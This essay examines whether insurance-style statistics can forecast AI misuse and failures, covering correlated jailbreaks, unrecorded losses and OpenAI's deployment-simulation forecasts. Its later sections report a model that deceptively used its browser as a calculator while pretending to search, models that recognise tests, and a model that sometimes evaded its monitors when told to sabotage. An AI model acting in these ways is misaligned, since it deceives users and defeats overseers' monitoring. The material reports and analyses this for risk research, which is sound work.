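Terrorism is harder to model because large attacks are rare and the attackers respond to security. Gordon Woo built an early model of it for Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a company that estimates losses from catastrophes. In *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, Woo compares his task to a seismologist's. An analyst can estimate the yearly earthquake risk to a set of buildings in California even though nobody can predict the date of the next great earthquake there.

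He argued that major attacks do not follow a Poisson process, because each success changes the chance of the next. Governments tighten security after an attack, and terrorists may wait until it relaxes. In his simplest model, attacks succeed at a rate of U per year while security is relaxed. A success makes security strict, and no major attack succeeds until it relaxes again, which happens at a rate of V per year. The average wait is 1/U years for an attack and then 1/V years for security to relax, so the long-run rate of successful attacks is

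1 / (1/U + 1/V) = UV/(U + V)

If U is 0.5 and V is 0.25, the two waits are 2 and 4 years, and a major attack succeeds every 6 years on average. If governments kept security strict for 8 years instead of 4, the interval would be 10 years. The model therefore gives a long-run frequency of successful attacks by attackers who plan and wait.

U and V are hard to find. Terrorists also switch to weaker targets when defenders protect the obvious ones, so even a correct total wouldn't show where the damage will fall. Thirteen years after the September 11 attacks, the finance magazine CFO quoted the insurance economist Robert Hartwig as saying that estimating the frequency of attacks accurately was "extraordinarily challenging, if not impossible in many circumstances". Since 2002, the American government has promised to pay part of insurers' losses from very large attacks.

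In its later work, RMS relied heavily on the chance that the authorities would discover a plot, and estimated that a plot with ten members had only a 5% chance of escaping detection. If each member had the same independent chance of giving the plot away, that chance would be about 26%, and someone working alone would escape detection 74% of the time. An attacker who could replace nine accomplices with AI agents would therefore be much more likely to escape detection, and records of past human plots would not show this increase.

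### Do the insurers' conditions hold for language models?

Statistics on hostile acts seem to work best when many attackers act separately, each event does modest damage, somebody records the outcomes, and tools and defences change slowly. Burglary meets these conditions well, but misuse of language models meets them poorly, though some kinds come closer than others.

Language models have many attackers, but the attacks do not succeed independently, because people copy jailbreaks and a few organisations can send much of the hostile traffic. Suppose a developer expects 1,000 harmful incidents a year. If the incidents are independent, the standard deviation is about 32. If they come in independent batches of 100 that share a technique, the developer expects ten batches, and the standard deviation is about 316, so a year with 1,600 incidents would be unremarkable.

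Businesses that use the same model can also all be affected by the same failure. The think tank CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, compares this risk to terrorism or a pandemic, because one failure could lead thousands of unrelated customers to file insurance claims.

The damage from one event is also hard to limit. An insurer can cap its payout in the contract, and specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. A developer assessing its model's safety has to count all the harm. Suppose criminals use a model for 1,000 small frauds a year, costing $1 million in total, and each year also carries a 2% chance of an attack costing $1 billion. The possible attack adds $20 million to the expected yearly cost, but a ten-year record would have an 82% chance of containing only the frauds.

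Outcomes often go unrecorded. A company with cyber insurance knows when its files are locked and has to report the attack to get paid, but a fraud victim may never know that a model wrote the message. Even insurers have trouble recognising AI's part in a loss. The insurer Allianz says that many AI-related losses are recorded under other headings, such as cyber or product liability, as Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*. Businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk, but it isn't among the top 20 causes of claims.

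A RAND study of insurers' filings helps explain the gap. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, it found that most insurers neither cover nor exclude AI losses explicitly. Others want to avoid the risk, and American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage related to AI. Much of this concerns mistakes by a company's own AI systems, and lawsuits over them, so it is only indirect evidence about misuse.

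Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that existing policies already cover AI liability without naming it, and that dedicated AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They could well be right about the market, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Growth also wouldn't show that insurers can measure the risk well, because an insurer can sell a policy on a risk it measures badly if it caps the payout.

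Rapid change is probably the biggest obstacle. The average time attackers take to exploit a software flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike that Hinton cites. CrowdStrike also reported an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks in 2025, but cyber claims per policy fell slightly that year, which suggests that losses don't have to rise in proportion to attacks. Jim Williamson, an insurance chief executive interviewed by Sclafane (2026) for *Mythos Myths*, argues that defenders still have the advantage. However, the claims figures end in 2025, before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026.

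Defences change quickly too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to an automated prompt injection attacker rose from 96.23% to 99.79% of attempts, which means the attacker's success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. A forecast based on the old rate would have been about 18 times too high. A new attack could make a forecast too low by a similar factor.

A developer could probably forecast next month's casual jailbreaks or small romance scams fairly well, because there are many of them and each does limited damage. The record of past misuse is least useful for forecasting rare, serious misuse by capable groups, which meets none of the four conditions.

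### When a successful jailbreak does no harm

Insurance statistics count losses, whereas most AI safety tests count harmful replies. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that such tests measure the wrong thing, because whether a reply does harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose, and what other defences they meet.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model never processes. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Email scanners and lists of known malicious sites can do much better because they use information about the link.

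They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. In their view, information about pathogens is already available, and the harder steps are getting materials, growing cells in a laboratory and spreading the result. Most questions a terrorist would ask also come up in ordinary biology. They accept that some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that models should refuse to produce it.

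This argument concerns h(x) in the formula for expected harm. If a bank stops every fraudulent payment, a jailbreak that produces perfect scam letters does little damage, so a jailbreak success rate can overstate harm. It can also understate harm, because a model that never gives a forbidden answer can still write a phishing email.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that vehicle engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather, whereas work on leading AI models usually considers dangers apart from any particular use. But while a car's developer can choose the roads, the developer of a general chatbot has little control over what someone does with a reply after copying it.

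The advice to put most defences outside the model is less convincing when those defences are slow. Hinton cites Verizon figures showing that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws that the American government lists as under attack, down from 38%. If attackers need 10 hours and defenders need weeks, a safeguard that delays the attacker is worth having. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, similarly argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it.

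Recorded harm might also be low only because past models were weak. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models' ability to find software flaws automatically added little risk. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. A thousand harmless jailbreaks of a 2024 model would give almost no information about what a jailbreak of Astra could do.

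Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this. They wanted red teams to give early warning of new abilities, and gave the example of a model that could automate a whole cyberattack, from researching a victim to hiding the evidence. Criminals now use agents for much of that work, so by their own test there is more reason for concern than in 2024.

The other reply is that harm has occurred but nobody has traced it to a model. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's centre for AI risk and claims, calls confirmed AI losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". An insurer has a commercial interest in saying so, and nobody can count unidentified losses. Still, a low count is weak evidence of safety if investigators would miss most cases. If they find one case in 50, finding none is compatible, at the 95% level, with up to about 150 real cases.

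### Failures that nobody is trying to cause

Most people who use a chatbot don't want it to invent a fact, lie about having finished a task or delete their files, so they have no reason to search for or share queries that cause these failures. If anything, they stop using the model for tasks it does badly. Ordinary sampling remains sound for such failures if, as with counting a car's miles, there is enough data, a stable usage profile and a reliable way to recognise a failure.

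OpenAI has begun to take such a sample before a model's release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of failure. They used the share of replies with each failure as a forecast, then compared it with the rate in real use after release.

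OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a failure occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, such a forecast would be 15 or about 7.

The researchers also tested whether the method could predict which failures would become more or less common. Among failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and where they could compare the method with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and predictions from the prompts were right 54% of the time. Across all kinds of failure, the method was right 84% of the time.

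A much simpler method, assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as the old model, forecast its rates about as well as the simulation did. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure but no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed substantially. Developers most need a forecast in such cases, but 11 are too few to be sure of the advantage.

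Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. With a perfect copy of the live service, changes in users' conversations would still have caused errors of up to about 2.5-fold.

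This is direct evidence that the profile of ordinary use can be fairly stable from one model to the next. It is less stable over longer periods. When the researchers replaced recent traffic with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found errors about 37 times larger for agent-related failures than for other failures. Few people were giving chatbots long tasks with tools when the WildChat conversations took place.

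Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other systems. OpenAI has another model imitate the results of those actions, using records of the original task and copies of the code. When the simulation used these materials, a model trying to tell simulated work from real work did no better than chance. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran it on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags from a monitor for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor did. This is encouraging, but the result depends on the monitor detecting what the model does. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes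 evade its monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

The method can't measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million conversations.

The 20 kinds of failure include help with violence and biological weapons, and some of the people who asked for that help were presumably hostile. The replay uses messages they wrote for the previous model and ends after one reply, so nobody rephrases a request that the new model refuses. OpenAI therefore uses the method to supplement red teaming.
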